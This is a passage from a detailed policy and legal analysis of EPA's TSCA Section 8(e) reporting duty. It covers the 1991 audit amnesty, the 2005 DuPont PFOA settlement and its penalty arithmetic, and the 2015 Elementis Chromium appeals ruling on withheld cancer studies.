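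EPA also extended the deadlines. Registration eventually closed on 1 July 1991, and companies had until 30 October 1992 to submit their toxicology studies, a year longer than EPA had first planned. Companies were still asking what to look for well into the search. In December 1991 a group of participants sent EPA further questions about health effects, which EPA did not answer until April 1992.

### What the cap did to the incentive to search

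A company with only human studies to report would pay $990,000 for the first 66 and reach the $1 million cap with the 67th, after which further studies would add nothing to the penalty. A company with only animal or laboratory studies would pay $996,000 for the first 166 and reach the cap with the 167th. A company with 30 human studies would reach the cap with its 92nd animal or laboratory study.

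Below the cap, each additional study added to a company's penalty, which gave it some reason to decide that a doubtful study was not reportable. But paying $6,000 to submit a study also protected the company from a much larger fine. If EPA later found a study that was five years late and charged one-thirtieth of the daily maximum, the rate its 1999 penalty policy set for less disruptive breaches, the fine would be about $1.5 million. On those figures, a company could expect to save money by submitting the study if it thought the chance of having to pay the fine was above about 0.4%. A cautious lawyer would have advised submitting most doubtful studies.

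Once a company's penalties reached the cap, it had even less reason to be selective. It could submit more studies without paying more in penalties, and each one was safe from a later penalty. Its only further costs were for searching its files and preparing the submissions. The cap therefore encouraged the companies with the largest backlogs to keep looking, as EPA wanted, but also to send in studies of little importance. EPA said in April 1991 that it did not want companies to adopt a "data dump" strategy.

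### How much had gone unreported

By 1996 EPA had settled with 123 companies. The programme capped each company's penalty at $1 million, so together they could have paid at most $123 million. EPA's memo on the later DuPont settlement said that "several" companies had paid $1 million, so the total must have been far lower.

Each of those several companies must have submitted at least 67 studies, and probably about 167 or more, because most of what firms report under Section 8(e) comes from toxicity tests rather than observations of people. Firms that report today average about 16 notices a year each. At that rate, 167 studies would take more than ten years to accumulate, and Section 8(e) had been in force for only fourteen years when the programme began.

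Hathaway and colleagues give the number of studies for the whole industry only as "thousands". EPA had received 25,222 notices by December 2025, including the audit programme's submissions, so subtracting the notices that firms sent in the ordinary way gives a rough estimate of the programme's share. The ordinary rate cannot have been as high as the recent average of 552 a year, because 49 years at that rate would produce more than 27,000 notices. The table gives estimates for some lower rates, including the 343 a year that EPA earlier assumed.

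| Assumed ordinary notices per year | Notices before the programme | Submissions from the programme | Share of findings unreported before 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 throughout | 6,300 | 3,200 | 33% |
| 343 throughout | 4,800 | 8,400 | 64% |
| 250 throughout | 3,500 | 13,000 | 79% |
| 100 before 1991, 343 afterwards | 1,400 | 11,800 | 89% |

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate, but the higher shares are more plausible. Companies that held studies back sent fewer notices, so the rate before 1991 was probably below the long-run average. More than half of the findings that participating companies eventually treated as reportable had therefore probably stayed in their files.

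That does not mean that more than half of all serious findings had gone unreported. Given the penalties, some firms must have sent in studies that Section 8(e) did not cover, and every such study inflates the estimate. Some submissions may also have been studies from before 1977. Hathaway and colleagues read the guidance as saying that a company can "obtain" such a study again when someone finds it while clearing out a file. The figures also leave out companies that never joined and reportable studies that participants did not submit, which lowers the estimate. A count of notices also treats them all equally, so a skin-sensitisation test counts for as much as evidence of cancer.

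EPA had little capacity to work out which of the studies mattered. In September 1994 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that EPA had reviewed the risks of about 1,200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when its reviews of new chemicals began in 1979. EPA was reviewing about 100 a year.

### Contamination, and what DuPont left out

The programme worked much less well for contamination of air, soil and water. When EPA suspended its contamination criteria in June 1991, it also postponed the contamination half of the programme. The deadline for reporting old contamination data would be six months after EPA issued new guidance, and until then companies were to follow the wording of the statute.

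EPA's 1993 draft suggested that three reports of a chemical at different sites might amount to "widespread" contamination, and that levels below the legal limit for drinking water might still be reportable. Many companies objected.

EPA could not leave the settlements open until the final guidance of 2003, so over five years it issued a series of Federal Register notices, letters to individual companies, "enforcement waivers" for the audit period, and amendments and addenda to the agreements. It later conceded that these statements seemed "to have left some ambiguity" about what firms had to report between February 1991 and June 1996. Judge Gunning, who heard EPA's later case against DuPont, had to read the company's consent agreement together with its audit agreement and a revised addendum, and wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense" of them. The confusion later weakened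 EPA's case over PFOA in tap water.

DuPont signed its consent order on 3 October 1996, settling the violations it had disclosed under the programme. It had not submitted the 1981 results showing PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers and a newborn baby. The confusion over contamination does not explain this omission, because blood tests on workers are not measurements of air, soil or water. Reporting the results under the programme would have cost DuPont at most $15,000, or nothing more if its penalties had already reached the cap.

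DuPont's staff may have overlooked the results, or they may have decided that the results were not reportable, as the company later argued. The agreement gave EPA no way to tell which, because the final report covered only what DuPont had chosen to submit. EPA could still penalise DuPont for wrongly leaving out a study, but only if it learned that the study existed.

### Whether an amnesty is worth it

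EPA gave up less than the full difference between $6,000 and $9.1 million, because no EPA judge had ever imposed the daily maximum for a breach of Section 8(e). Until 2005, the largest settlements under the provision were the $1 million payments from the audit programme itself. To collect more through ordinary enforcement, EPA would have had to find thousands of studies one at a time in the files of companies that did not want to disclose them. The programme gave EPA those studies within two years, along with a clearer set of rules on toxicology.

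The fixed penalties also seem to have mattered. *Environmental Auditing Since EPA's 1986 Audit Policy* (Frey and Johnson, 2000), co-written by a senior lawyer in EPA's Chicago office, described how EPA and the Justice Department usually treated companies that looked for their own violations. From 1986, EPA's general policy was to take honest efforts into account case by case, but not to promise lighter enforcement in exchange for an audit. The Justice Department's 1991 policy asked prosecutors to consider whether a company had made a "voluntary, timely and complete disclosure", which in practice left the outcome to the prosecutor's discretion. Some companies avoided criminal charges by disclosing violations, but they almost always had to agree to an expensive civil settlement.

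EPA's penalty policies for TSCA already allowed some leniency for companies that reported their own violations, yet thousands of studies had remained unreported. Under the audit programme, a company could calculate its maximum penalty before signing anything. The effect of knowing this maximum is hard to separate from that of the recent enforcement cases, which had shown companies that withholding studies was risky.

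Leniency without that pressure may achieve little. By August 1999, 24 states had passed laws that kept environmental audits confidential, protected companies from penalties for violations they disclosed, or did both. Frey and Johnson cite a study for the National Conference of State Legislatures which found that these laws had no effect on how much companies audited themselves or disclosed. The state laws differed from EPA's offer in many ways, but an important one is that most of them had no end date, so a company lost nothing by putting off its search.

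An amnesty is also unfair to companies that obeyed the law. They had reported promptly and dealt with the consequences, while their competitors kept quiet for years and then settled for a few thousand dollars a study. Apart from a higher penalty for human data, EPA charged the same amount for each study whether it was a month or fourteen years late, and whether the effect was mild or lethal. If companies come to expect another amnesty, they also have a reason to hold back new findings until it arrives. EPA tried to prevent this by calling the programme a one-time offer, but its repeated extensions must have made the deadlines look less firm.

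The more serious weakness was that EPA relied on companies to apply the same judgement that had caused the problem. The new guide could help a firm that had honestly misread Section 8(e) to correct itself, but a firm that still believed its data showed no substantial risk, or preferred not to raise the subject, could search its files, certify that the audit was complete and leave the study unreported. EPA could have made this harder by requiring a list of every study the company had reviewed, with a brief reason for each one it withheld, and then asking to see a sample. Some companies would probably have refused to join on those terms, but EPA could have asked about a title such as "Births and Pregnancies", the heading on DuPont's 1981 chart.

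## How EPA learned of the PFOA data and settled with DuPont in 2005

EPA learned what DuPont had found about PFOA because a farmer, Wilbur Tennant, sued the company over his dead cattle. The herd drank from a creek that ran past a DuPont landfill near Washington Works. Tennant filmed a mound of froth on the water at a spot where he said he had found two dead cattle and two dead deer. Robert Bilott, who had spent eight years defending companies in environmental cases, took the family's suit. Nathaniel Rich told the story in *The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare* (2016), a magazine profile of Bilott.

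In autumn 2000 Bilott asked the court to order DuPont to hand over its PFOA documents, and the court did so despite the company's protests. DuPont sent dozens of boxes containing more than 110,000 unsorted pages, some of them fifty years old. Bilott spent months putting them in date order. They included the 1981 chart headed "Births and Pregnancies".

EPA later dated these exchanges in its complaint, which is part of the *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (2005), the settlement papers from its head of enforcement, Granta Nakayama. DuPont gave Bilott the chart on 24 September 2000 and the tap-water results on about 18 October, after reviewing both for the lawsuit. It sent neither to EPA. DuPont's staff might have overlooked the blood results during the 1991–1992 audit, but its lawyers had read them by autumn 2000.

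DuPont had submitted 1,380 studies under the audit programme, and the fixed penalties would have come to $8,427,000 without the $1 million cap. Because of the cap, adding the 1981 blood results would have cost the company nothing, so the cost of reporting does not explain the earlier omission.

DuPont had considered the water results and decided not to report them. In January 2000, DuPont lawyer Andrea Malinowski explained the decision to General Electric, which had asked about PFOA. She wrote that 3M had already sent EPA toxicology studies, and that DuPont had told the agency about PFOA in a discharge to the Ohio River, in groundwater under a waste site and in the Lubeck wells. EPA called these reasons misleading. None of the earlier reports had given the PFOA levels in people's tap water or disclosed that those levels were above DuPont's own guideline.

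### From Bilott's letter to EPA's complaint

On 6 March 2001 Bilott sent EPA and several other agencies a letter titled *Request For Immediate Governmental Action/Regulation Relating To Dupont's C-8 Releases*, with at least 130 attachments. He asked regulators to act on PFOA and gave notice that the Tennants intended to sue under TSCA and two other federal laws. He wrote the letter for the Tennant family, although EPA later wrote that the documents came from a class action.

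The class action began later that year. Joe Kiger, a local teacher, had spent months asking government offices about his drinking water. Someone at EPA's local branch, who had heard that the Tennant case involved PFOA, suggested he call Bilott. According to Type Investigations (2015), Bilott then realised that the contamination covered the whole water district.

Within about two weeks of the March letter, DuPont asked EPA to treat five of the attachments as confidential business information (*DuPont Confidential Business Information Claim*, Malinowski, 2001). EPA's regional office in Philadelphia wrote to the company on 24 July to ask about its use of PFOA. EPA began a priority review of the chemical in September 2002 and published a preliminary risk assessment in April 2003.

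That same month, the advocacy organisation EWG, which had spent early 2003 working through the documents from the lawsuit, asked EPA to investigate DuPont for breaking Section 8(e). In July DuPont sent EPA some, but not all, of its water results. Early in 2004 EPA checked the files on the plant's hazardous-waste permit and confirmed that DuPont had left the 1981 results out of its 1997 reply. The agency filed its first complaint on 8 July 2004, more than three years after Bilott's letter and fifteen months after EWG's petition.

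EPA already had much of the evidence for that complaint in March 2001. It may have spent some of the intervening time trying to understand PFOA, which it had only recently begun to study closely. The petition probably also helped EPA bring the complaint by turning a large collection of documents into a specific allegation under Section 8(e). Because of the time limit on penalties, the delay reduced the amount EPA could seek.

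### The eight counts

The first complaint had three counts, and EPA added a fourth in a second complaint on 6 December 2004. EPA based the last four counts on information DuPont handed over afterwards, and brought and settled them at the same time. Seven of the eight counts were under Section 8(e). The other, Count 3, was under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the federal hazardous-waste law, because DuPont's waste permit required it to answer EPA's questions.

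| Count | What EPA said DuPont had failed to send | Law | Penalty under EPA's policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 1981 blood results showing that PFOA crosses the human placenta | TSCA | $183,837,500 |
| 2 | Results showing PFOA in public drinking water | TSCA | $1,036,433 |
| 3 | The 1981 results, when EPA asked for toxicological information in 1997 | Hazardous waste | $312,300 |
| 4 | Blood results from twelve residents | TSCA | $42,250 |
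| 5 | Blood results from ten more residents | TSCA | At most about $130,000 |
| 6–8 | Three inhalation studies on rats from 1997 | TSCA | About $4.5 million together |

EPA's memo on the settlement gives all these figures except the one for count 5, which comes from applying EPA's formula to a three-month delay. The total is about $190 million, and 97% of it comes from count 1, so EPA's lawyers based the settlement largely on what they thought they could win on that count.

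CBS News' *DuPont Stuck With Big Teflon Fine* reported a higher maximum penalty, of more than $300 million. That figure probably came from applying the full daily penalty to all three counts in the first complaint, which comes to about $313 million over the periods EPA alleged. EPA's policies did not support so large a claim, because they reserved the full daily rate for the most serious failures to report.

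### How EPA calculated the penalty for the 1981 data

The maximum penalty under TSCA was $25,000 a day until 30 January 1997, when an inflation adjustment raised it to $27,500. EPA counted the days of violation from 15 June 1981 to 6 March 2001, when Bilott's letter gave the agency the data.

- 5,709 days at $25,000 = $142,725,000
- 1,495 days at $27,500 = $41,112,500
- Total = $183,837,500

To claim this amount, EPA had to show both that DuPont's silence had "directly disrupted" the agency's ability to deal with a serious risk and that DuPont had committed a new violation on every day of those twenty years. The table shows the maximum for count 1 under each combination of outcomes. EPA calculated all but the smallest figure, which comes from applying both reductions.

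| | All twenty years count | Only the last five years count |
|---|---|---|
| Silence directly disrupted EPA's work | $183.8 million | $16.6 million |
| Silence did not directly disrupt it | $6.1 million | $0.55 million |

There was also a fifth possible outcome, in which the judge found that EPA had sued too late and could collect nothing.

#### Whether DuPont's silence disrupted EPA's work

Under EPA's penalty policy, a firm pays the full daily maximum if its failure to report directly disrupted the agency's response to an imminent hazard, an unreasonable risk or substantial endangerment. Otherwise, EPA generally divides that maximum by 30, which reduced the figure for count 1 to $6,127,917.

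EPA argued that it had no other human data on how PFOA passes from mother to fetus, and that it gives human data more weight than animal data. DuPont was prepared to argue that the blood results were merely confirmatory, and that no EPA judge had ever imposed the maximum daily penalty under Section 8(e).

EPA's evidence of actual disruption was weak. In the complaint it claimed only that its work on PFOA "might have been more expeditious" if it had received the data in 1981. After it received the data in 2001, it took eighteen months to begin a priority review, so DuPont could have argued that EPA would not have moved quickly in 1981 either. But EPA could not show what it would have done in 1981 because DuPont had withheld the data. A penalty rule that requires proof of disruption therefore favours the firms that hide their data most successfully.

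#### Whether EPA had sued too late

A general federal law gives agencies five years to seek civil penalties. In 1994, in a case between 3M and EPA, a federal appeals court in Washington held that the five years start when the violation occurs, even if the agency learns of it later. If DuPont had committed a single violation in June 1981, EPA's time to seek penalties would have expired in 1986, fifteen years before it saw the data.

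EPA answered that failing to report is a continuing violation. In its view, DuPont had a duty to inform EPA every day until it sent the data or knew that the agency had them from another source, so it broke the law again each day. EPA's Environmental Appeals Board had accepted similar arguments in 1997 and 1999 in cases that did not involve Section 8(e), but it did not decide the point for that section until the later Elementis case. DuPont could have replied that Section 8(e) requires a firm to inform EPA "immediately", which sounds like a single act with a deadline.

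EPA had the better argument, because the alternative would protect any firm that kept a study secret for five years. In a case about hazardous-waste permits, the Board had called a similar result "fundamentally absurd". But DuPont could have accepted that its violation continued until 2001 and still argued that penalties should cover only the five years before the complaint. That would have limited penalties to the period from 8 July 1999 to 6 March 2001, for which EPA calculated a maximum of $16,582,500 at $27,500 a day.

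EPA's delay had made this figure much smaller. If the agency had sued within a year of Bilott's letter, the five years before the complaint would have included at least 1,461 days of DuPont's silence, worth about $40 million. Each further day of delay cut another $27,500 from the amount EPA could be sure of claiming if DuPont won this argument.

### Why the tap-water count might have yielded nothing

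Count 2 depended on what EPA had promised during the 1991 audit programme. In June 1996 DuPont and EPA signed a revised addendum to the company's audit agreement, in which EPA agreed not to seek Section 8(e) penalties over contamination data that "predates the effective date of the final revised guidance". EPA published that guidance in June 2003. DuPont argued that EPA had given up its claim because the company's water results dated from 1984 to 1991.

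EPA replied that the audit covered only data from before the programme began in 1991, and that the 1996 promise applied only from then on. Between those dates, companies still had to obey the statute. EPA therefore relied on a September 1991 meeting where DuPont discussed its water results, and on further results DuPont obtained that November.

Both sides found support in the next clause, which waived penalties for contamination data that companies had already submitted under the audit. EPA said this clause would be pointless if the first one already covered all data from before 2003. DuPont said the first clause protected companies that had not submitted such data, while the second protected companies that had submitted it and would otherwise owe $6,000 a study.

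DuPont's reading fits the wording better, because the first clause has no starting date. EPA had also told companies in a covering letter that it would enforce the new guidance "on a prospective basis only". But DuPont had asked Judge Barbara Gunning to dismiss the count without a hearing, which required showing that the agreement had only one reasonable meaning. She refused in 2005, noting that EPA, which had drafted the addendum, had changed its interpretation several times during the case. She also refused to decide count 3 without a hearing.

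In the settlement, EPA limited count 2 to the years 1992 to 1996 and applied the lower daily rate, which gave the $1,036,433 in the table. EPA might not have won even that amount. All of those days were more than five years before the complaint, so if DuPont won the argument about the time limit, EPA would get nothing for count 2, even if EPA's promise did not cover the data. DuPont could also argue that EPA had not given it fair notice of what to report, since the agency had suspended its contamination criteria in June 1991.

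### The settlement

EPA announced the settlement on 14 December 2005, and the Environmental Appeals Board approved it a week later. DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend $6.25 million on two projects. The first four counts accounted for $10 million of the penalties and $5 million of the project spending. The other four added $250,000 in penalties and $1.25 million in project spending. They included the three rat studies, for which EPA's policy suggested $4.5 million.

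EPA (2005) called DuPont's penalty the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under any environmental law. It was also more than ten times the previous record under Section 8(e), set by the capped payments in the audit programme.

The trade magazine ENR reported that DuPont settled "without any admission of liability". Stacey Mobley, DuPont's general counsel, said the company and EPA had interpreted the reporting rules differently. He told CBS News that DuPont could have fought the case for several years but wanted it over, and that the company knew of no effects of PFOA on human health. That June, most members of a scientific panel reviewing EPA's draft risk assessment had concluded that PFOA was "likely" to cause cancer in people.

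The penalty was 5.6% of the theoretical maximum for count 1 alone, or about $1,400 a day over that count's 7,204 days. This seems low, given that EPA said it believed it would win both of the main arguments. If EPA had thought it had only a 50% chance of winning each, and the two were independent, the expected penalty would have been about $52 million, the average of the four amounts in the second table.

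EPA had reasons to accept less. The penalty policy was only guidance, so the judge could have imposed a smaller amount even if EPA won both arguments. The claim might also have failed, and a trial and appeals would have taken years. The settlement was defensible, but EPA seems to have been less confident of winning than its memo suggests, or to have expected the judge to impose far less than the maximum.

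The settlement was also small compared with what DuPont earned from PFOA. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lawyer "became DuPont's worst nightmare" by uncovering toxic pollution*, an extract from Rich's article, puts the $16.5 million settlement at less than 2% of the company's profits on PFOA that year. That would mean DuPont made more than $825 million in profit from PFOA that year, presumably by selling products made with it. DuPont had already set aside $15 million for the case.

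EPA is supposed to consider what a company gained by breaking the law, but it added nothing to DuPont's penalty for any such gain. Its standard method for estimating the gain from reporting violations gave a figure much smaller than the penalty. Any real gain to DuPont would have come from making Teflon with PFOA for longer, or with fewer controls, than EPA would have allowed had it known more, and that is much harder to estimate.

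The larger project, worth $5 million, was to test whether nine of DuPont's products break down into PFOA. EPA had wanted to know where the PFOA in people's blood came from, so the project matched the violation well. The testing proved harder than expected, and in 2013 EPA and DuPont agreed to spend the remaining $1.5 million on laboratory instruments for two universities. The smaller project, worth $1.25 million, was for safer chemistry teaching in schools near the plant.

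### Did other companies report more?

In its memo, EPA reported a "significant increase" in Section 8(e) notices since it filed the complaint in July 2004. It also noted more voluntary "For Your Information" submissions. It gave no figures for either.

A proper test would need the number of notices for several years before and after 2004. The annual figures in EPA's recent paperwork filings are too late to show what happened. Even a clear rise after July 2004 could be due to the new guidance on contamination that EPA had issued a year earlier. EPA also had an interest in describing the case as a success when it asked the Board to approve a penalty that was a small fraction of the maximum.

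The increase is still plausible. A company that saw DuPont facing a nine-figure maximum penalty had good reason to check its own files, and sending EPA a doubtful study had little downside. The rise in voluntary submissions also suggests that companies were being cautious, although trade associations, unions and members of the public can make voluntary submissions too.

DuPont's own conduct is better evidence. After the first complaint, it still failed to report the twelve residents' blood results on time. But in May 2006, five months after the settlement, it told EPA that it had failed to submit 176 rat toxicity studies of chemicals that might be used in products such as paints, sealants and water repellents.

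EPA decided that 57 of the studies showed a substantial risk. In December 2010 DuPont paid $3.3 million to settle those violations, or about $58,000 a study. That was nearly ten times what it would have paid for each animal study under the audit programme before reaching the cap. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, reported that the settlement added to DuPont's long record of environmental violations.

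The 2010 case is weak evidence that the 2005 penalty failed to deter DuPont, because the company had withheld the studies before May 2006 and disclosed them itself. The timing suggests that the PFOA case led DuPont to search its files again, this time without a $1 million cap. The 2010 case does show that neither the 1991 audit nor the 2004 complaint was enough to make DuPont report everything promptly.

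### The criminal inquiry and the end of PFOA

When DuPont settled with EPA, it still faced a federal criminal investigation over PFOA, which led to no charges. Prosecutors would have had to prove that DuPont broke the law knowingly or willfully, which is much harder than proving that a notice was late. The company's 1991 decision that the water data were not reportable would have helped it claim an honest mistake.

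In January 2006 EPA invited DuPont and seven other companies to join its PFOA Stewardship Program. All eight agreed to cut their emissions of PFOA and related chemicals by 95% from 2000 levels by 2010, and to work towards eliminating them by 2015. Because the programme was voluntary, EPA did not have to prove that PFOA posed an unreasonable risk, which TSCA would have required for a ban.

DuPont gave the programme too much credit for the company's emissions cuts. In Environmental Protection's *Consent Order Sets Interim Drinking Water Standard for Teflon Chemical* (2006), the company said it had cut its US emissions by 97% since 2000 as part of its commitment to the programme. But Mobley had already claimed a 98% cut in December 2005, before the programme began. By then DuPont faced EPA's complaints, the class action and close public attention, any of which could have encouraged the reduction.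 The programme's main contribution was to commit the whole industry to a date for ending its use of PFOA.

### Paying for silence and paying for harm

EPA can penalize a firm under Section 8(e) for failing to report a risk, even if the chemical injures no one. People who drank contaminated water had to sue for compensation and show that DuPont had exposed them to harm. These lawsuits cost DuPont and its successors far more than the penalties did. DuPont transferred Washington Works to a new company, Chemours, in 2015. It later split again, and Corteva took its agricultural business.

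| Year | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $1 million | Studies DuPont disclosed in the audit programme |
| 2005 | $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million for projects | The eight counts on PFOA and related chemicals |
| 2010 | $3.3 million | 57 unreported rat studies |
| 2005 | More than $107 million | Class action by residents whose water contained PFOA |
| 2017 | About $671 million, shared with Chemours | More than 3,500 injury claims by members of that class |
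| 2023 | $1.185 billion, shared with Chemours and Corteva | PFAS in public water systems across the United States |
| 2025 | Up to $2 billion, shared with Chemours and Corteva | PFAS and other pollution in New Jersey |

The three penalties for failing to report total $14.55 million. The class action and the injury claims, both over PFOA in the drinking water around Washington Works, cost about $778 million, more than fifty times as much. The 2023 settlement brings the total for the first three civil settlements to almost $2 billion, about 135 times the penalties, but that comparison exaggerates the difference because the 2023 settlement also covers other chemicals and places far from West Virginia.

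The class settlement also made the later injury claims possible, since it paid for the C8 Science Panel. By 2016, class members had filed 3,535 personal-injury cases, according to *Bilott Featured in the New York Times Magazine Article*, a notice from Bilott's law firm, Taft. Juries found for the plaintiffs in the first three trials, and DuPont then settled the rest.

In the class action, residents also accused DuPont of deliberately withholding and misrepresenting information about the danger. Juries in the injury trials saw many of the documents Bilott had obtained. In the last of the three trials, a jury awarded a man with testicular cancer $2 million in compensation and $10.5 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages were slightly larger than EPA's record penalty.

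## Elementis Chromium: a withheld cancer study that EPA's guidance excused

Two of DuPont's main defences were that EPA had sued too late and that the 1981 blood results merely confirmed what the agency already knew. DuPont settled before any judge had finally ruled on either. In March 2015 the Environmental Appeals Board ruled on similar arguments from another company, Elementis Chromium. It rejected the argument that EPA had sued too late but accepted a version of the other, so Elementis paid no penalty for withholding a cancer study for about six years.

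### The study and the workplace limit

Elementis makes chromium chemicals. Workers who inhale one form of the metal, hexavalent chromium, have a higher risk of lung cancer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, allowed about 52 micrograms of it per cubic metre of air but was considering a much stricter limit. Meanwhile, an industry group commissioned a study of lung cancer among workers at four modern chromium plants.

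Elementis received the study in October 2002. One company official decided alone that Elementis did not have to report it, without consulting either Section 8(e) or EPA's guidance. Elementis then took part in OSHA's rulemaking, where it criticised a government study of workers at an older plant and did not mention its own. OSHA set the new limit at 5 micrograms in 2006. EPA obtained the industry study by subpoena in 2008, too late for OSHA to consider it.

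In November 2013 an EPA administrative law judge ordered Elementis to pay $2,571,800. Over six years that is just under $1,200 a day, slightly above the reduced rate in EPA's penalty policy, which is one-thirtieth of the daily maximum. Lawyers for the chemical industry worried more about the precedent than the amount. Bergeson & Campbell's *ALJ Decision Imposing Large Fine for TSCA Section 8(e) Penalty* (2014) called the case highly fact-specific, but warned that if the decision survived an appeal, EPA might use it to expand what firms had to report.

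### Two studies, two doses

Both studies found more lung cancer than expected. They measured each worker's cumulative exposure, which is the concentration of chromium in the air multiplied by the years spent breathing it. For example, ten years at 5 micrograms per cubic metre gives a cumulative exposure of 50.

In the industry study, the excess of lung cancer was statistically significant at a cumulative exposure of 325. In the government study, it was significant at 15.6, about one twenty-first as high. The table shows how long someone would have to work at each of OSHA's limits to reach these exposures.

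| Concentration in the air | Time to reach 325 (industry study) | Time to reach 15.6 (government study) |
|---|---|---|
| 52 micrograms, the old limit | About 6 years | Under 4 months |
| 5 micrograms, the limit set in 2006 | 65 years | About 3 years |

Someone who had read only the industry study would have been wrong to conclude that 5 micrograms was safe because nobody works for 65 years. The dose at which an excess becomes significant depends partly on how many workers the researchers followed. Suppose a group would normally have two deaths from lung cancer and exposure doubles the risk. Four deaths would then be typical, but chance alone would produce four or more about one time in seven, so the result would not be significant. In a group ten times as large, chance alone would at least double the number of deaths less than one time in 10,000.

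Elementis did not have to report the industry study because the cancer it found was already known to occur at a much lower dose. The exemption for corroborative information does not cover a serious effect found at a lower dose than before, so Elementis would have had to report the study if its dose had been the lower one.

Under this part of the exemption, a small study is more likely than a large one to qualify as corroborative, because it can usually detect excess risk only among the most heavily exposed workers. A firm that pays for a weak study of a known hazard therefore has a better chance of being allowed to withhold it.

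### How the Board reached its decision

#### The case was in time

Elementis argued that the five-year limit on penalties had expired. Its notice had been due in autumn 2002. If missing that deadline was a single violation, EPA had until late 2007 to seek penalties, and it had not seen the study by then.

The Board held that failing to report is a continuing violation, and that the five-year limit starts only when the firm submits the information. According to Bell's law-firm summary, *Environmental Appeals Board Issues Major Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) 8(e) Decision*, the Board had to explain why two lines of precedent did not apply. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court had held that the time limit for penalising fraud runs from the fraud itself, even if the agency discovers it years later. The Board had also held in earlier cases that failing to prepare annual records on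 PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, was not a continuing violation.

Both distinctions are reasonable. *Gabelli* settles when the limitations period starts for a violation that is over, while a firm that has not warned EPA is still violating its duty. An annual record covers one year and has a fixed due date, whereas EPA needs a warning about a chemical until it gets one. If DuPont had fought its case after this ruling, it would have had little chance of persuading an EPA judge that its violation ended on a single day in 1981, given that it stayed silent for twenty years.

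#### The study was reportable under the statute

Elementis next argued that Section 8(e) covered only the sentence stating the study's conclusion. The Board disagreed, holding that "information" includes the data, methods and other evidence behind a conclusion. Otherwise a firm could avoid reporting alarming data by having its contractor write a mild conclusion.

The Board said that information must have some degree of certainty, and not be speculative, to "reasonably support" a finding of substantial risk. An epidemiological study meets this test if its data are reliable, its design follows accepted scientific principles and its statistical methods are appropriate, and the industry study did. Bell sensibly cautioned firms against making too much of the phrase "degree of certainty", because the statute does not require proof.

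#### The guidance exempted it

Elementis would have lost under the statute alone. But EPA's guidance treats the agency as already "adequately informed" of well-established effects, and the Board found that lung cancer from hexavalent chromium was one. The industry study found this effect only at higher doses than earlier research had, so the Board classified the study as corroborative and reversed the penalty.

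A study that corroborates the conclusion that a chemical is dangerous can be reportable under the statute, but the guidance can exempt it if that danger is already well established. The outcome therefore depends on how strong the earlier evidence was, and a study that confirms what was only suspected is still reportable. DuPont's cord-blood result would not have qualified for the exemption, since nobody had established in 1981 that PFOA crossed the human placenta.

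### Was EPA right that the exposure data mattered?

EPA also argued that the study was reportable as new information about exposure, even if it revealed no new effect. The study described workers in modern plants, and regulators needed such data to set a limit for those plants. The Board replied that exposure data are reportable only if they reveal significant exposure that was previously unknown and unsuspected, and that had seemed unlikely from earlier data. The exposure in the study did not meet these criteria.

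The Board's answer fits the guidance. EPA's 1991 guide lists workplace air among the places where a firm might find a reportable exposure, but EPA was describing chemicals found in significant amounts where the agency did not know they were present. Hexavalent chromium is expected in the air of a chromium plant. EPA also called Section 8(e) an "early warning" mechanism for newly found hazards and exposures, and by 2002 hexavalent chromium was already known to cause lung cancer.

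EPA was nevertheless right about the value of the data. Once regulators know that a substance causes cancer, most of the remaining argument is about what dose causes it and under what conditions. A study that finds cancer only at high doses might support a less strict limit, or it might show that modern plants have not eliminated the risk. OSHA could not have judged what the industry study added without reading it.

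Under TSCA, EPA can also issue a rule requiring firms to submit unpublished health and safety studies, or subpoena them, as it did here. Although these powers work well when the agency knows what to ask for, they are a poor substitute for a reporting duty when only the industry knows that a study exists.

The strongest reason for the Board's decision is fair notice. EPA wrote and published the exemption, and firms had relied on it for years. If EPA could penalise a company for withholding a study that EPA's own guidance exempted, no firm could safely use the guidance, and cautious ones would flood the agency with duplicates. EPA could also have narrowed the exemption at any time.

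The fair notice argument fits Elementis less well, because the official who decided to withhold the study had not read the guidance and so could not have relied on it. The Board in effect asked whether the study was exempt, and did not require the company to have determined that at the time. This makes the rule predictable, but it also lets a firm withhold a study without any analysis and have its lawyers find a justification if EPA ever learns of it. Requiring firms to record their reasons when they decide to withhold a study would prevent this, and would add little work for those that take the duty seriously.

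### Disputing a hazard in public while withholding evidence of it

The exemption depends on what earlier research has established, regardless of what the firm says about that research. Elementis criticised the government study in the rulemaking but benefited from it in the penalty case. The lower dose in that study made the company's own results corroborative, so withholding them did not break Section 8(e).

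Other companies can also tell a regulator that the leading study of their product is flawed, withhold their own study showing the same disease, and later defend their silence by saying the disease was already well known. The regulator then has to decide whether the criticism is fair without knowing that the company's own study found the same disease. The withheld study may add little to the scientific case against the chemical, but it would help the regulator a good deal in deciding how much weight to give the company's objections.

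EPA could fix this without abolishing the exemption. It could deny the exemption to any firm that disputes the effect, or the main evidence for it, in a regulatory proceeding. It could also require firms to list the corroborative studies they withhold, as it could have done in the 1991 audit, and to give the lowest dose at which each effect appeared.

### What has changed since 2015

EPA has not used its power to narrow the exemption, and as of May 2026 it had not published its promised revision of the guidance. Keller and Heckman's *Environmental Appeals Board Decision in the Elementis Case* gave the definition of corroborative information as much prominence as the time limit. Firms deciding whether to withhold a study still have to consider both parts of the ruling.

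The ruling on continuing violations may be less secure than it looks, because no federal court reviewed it. The Board acts for EPA, so the agency's enforcement staff could not appeal to a court, and Elementis had no reason to because it had won. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington had rejected a comparable argument about employers who fail to record workplace injuries. The Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes in 2024, so a court would now also decide for itself what "immediately inform" means.

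*SEC v. Jarkesy*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2024, is a larger threat to EPA's penalties. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before one of its own judges. The Court held that the Seventh Amendment gave the manager a right to a jury trial. The fine was meant to punish and deter, and traditionally only courts of law could impose such penalties. The charge also closely resembled fraud under the common law, the law that judges developed through past cases.

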